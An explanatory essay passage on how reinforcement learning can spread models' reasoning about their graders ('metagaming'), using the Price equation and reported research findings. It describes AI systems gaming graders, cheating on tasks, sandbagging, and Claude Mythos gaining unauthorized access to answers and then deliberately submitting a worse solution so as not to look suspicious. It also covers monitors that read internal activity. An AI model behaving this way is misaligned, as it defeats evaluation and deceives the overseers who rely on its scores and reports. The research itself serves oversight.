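Graders don't reward students for thinking about graders, so it needs explaining why the habit would spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a factor w, the average level of a trait s changes by

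Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to get more reinforcement than answers without it. In a toy model with a fixed set of actions, a trait became more common when it merely went along with the quality that earned the reward, and less common when it went against it.

Suppose a student model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and each round of training gives those attempts 1.2 times the weight of the others because they score slightly better. Their share rises to 11.8% after one round and about 81% after 20. If they score the same on average as the others, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10%.

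Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduce a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, even a student that almost never thinks about reward at the start ends up doing so if the training is varied enough.

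This is awkward for developers, because varied training examples are also the usual remedy for shortcuts. But applying the specification is a general strategy too, so variety would also encourage it. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader departs from the specification. If the grader mistakes every sole trader for a private person, a student that anticipates the grader turns away Weber's customers and scores higher than one that applies the rule correctly. With an accurate grader, training would not favor either strategy. More accurate grading on edge cases should therefore reduce the pressure to anticipate the grader, although it can't remove a habit established by earlier training.

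### Thinking about graders after safety training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked metagaming from o3's capability training into the released model. They define metagaming as any reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. This includes reasoning about whether the scenario is a test or whether a hidden monitor will detect a forbidden tool call. Metagaming increased during capability training, even on tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer.

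Safety training affected metagaming unevenly. On an impossible coding task, the share of attempts with metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test that gives the model a reason to underperform, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the apparent success in the last result may mean either that the model learned to be honest for the intended reasons or that it learned to stop writing about graders. They are still working on a way to tell which.

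System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, contain related findings from 2026, and Højmark and colleagues collect several of them. Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored its work to those checks. Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

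A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, without any mention of grading in the prompt or the model's reasoning. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found separate internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to cheat in, and the distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a remark in the reasoning text because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior.

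Most of these cases involve coding tasks and cheating, and a model that looks for hidden unit tests might still apply a privacy policy in good faith. Reinforcement learning also does not always make good behavior fragile. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the improvements from rewarding beneficial traits persisted under adversarial pressure, although a model good at anticipating graders might also pass such tests.

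Written reasoning of this kind is rare in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses and about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal coding traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed the model realizing that it was in real use. If a student's honesty depended on consciously suspecting a grader, that suspicion would therefore be absent from most conversations. This makes tests on realistic chats more informative than tests on staged dilemmas, and anti-scheming training left the most deception on the realistic chats.
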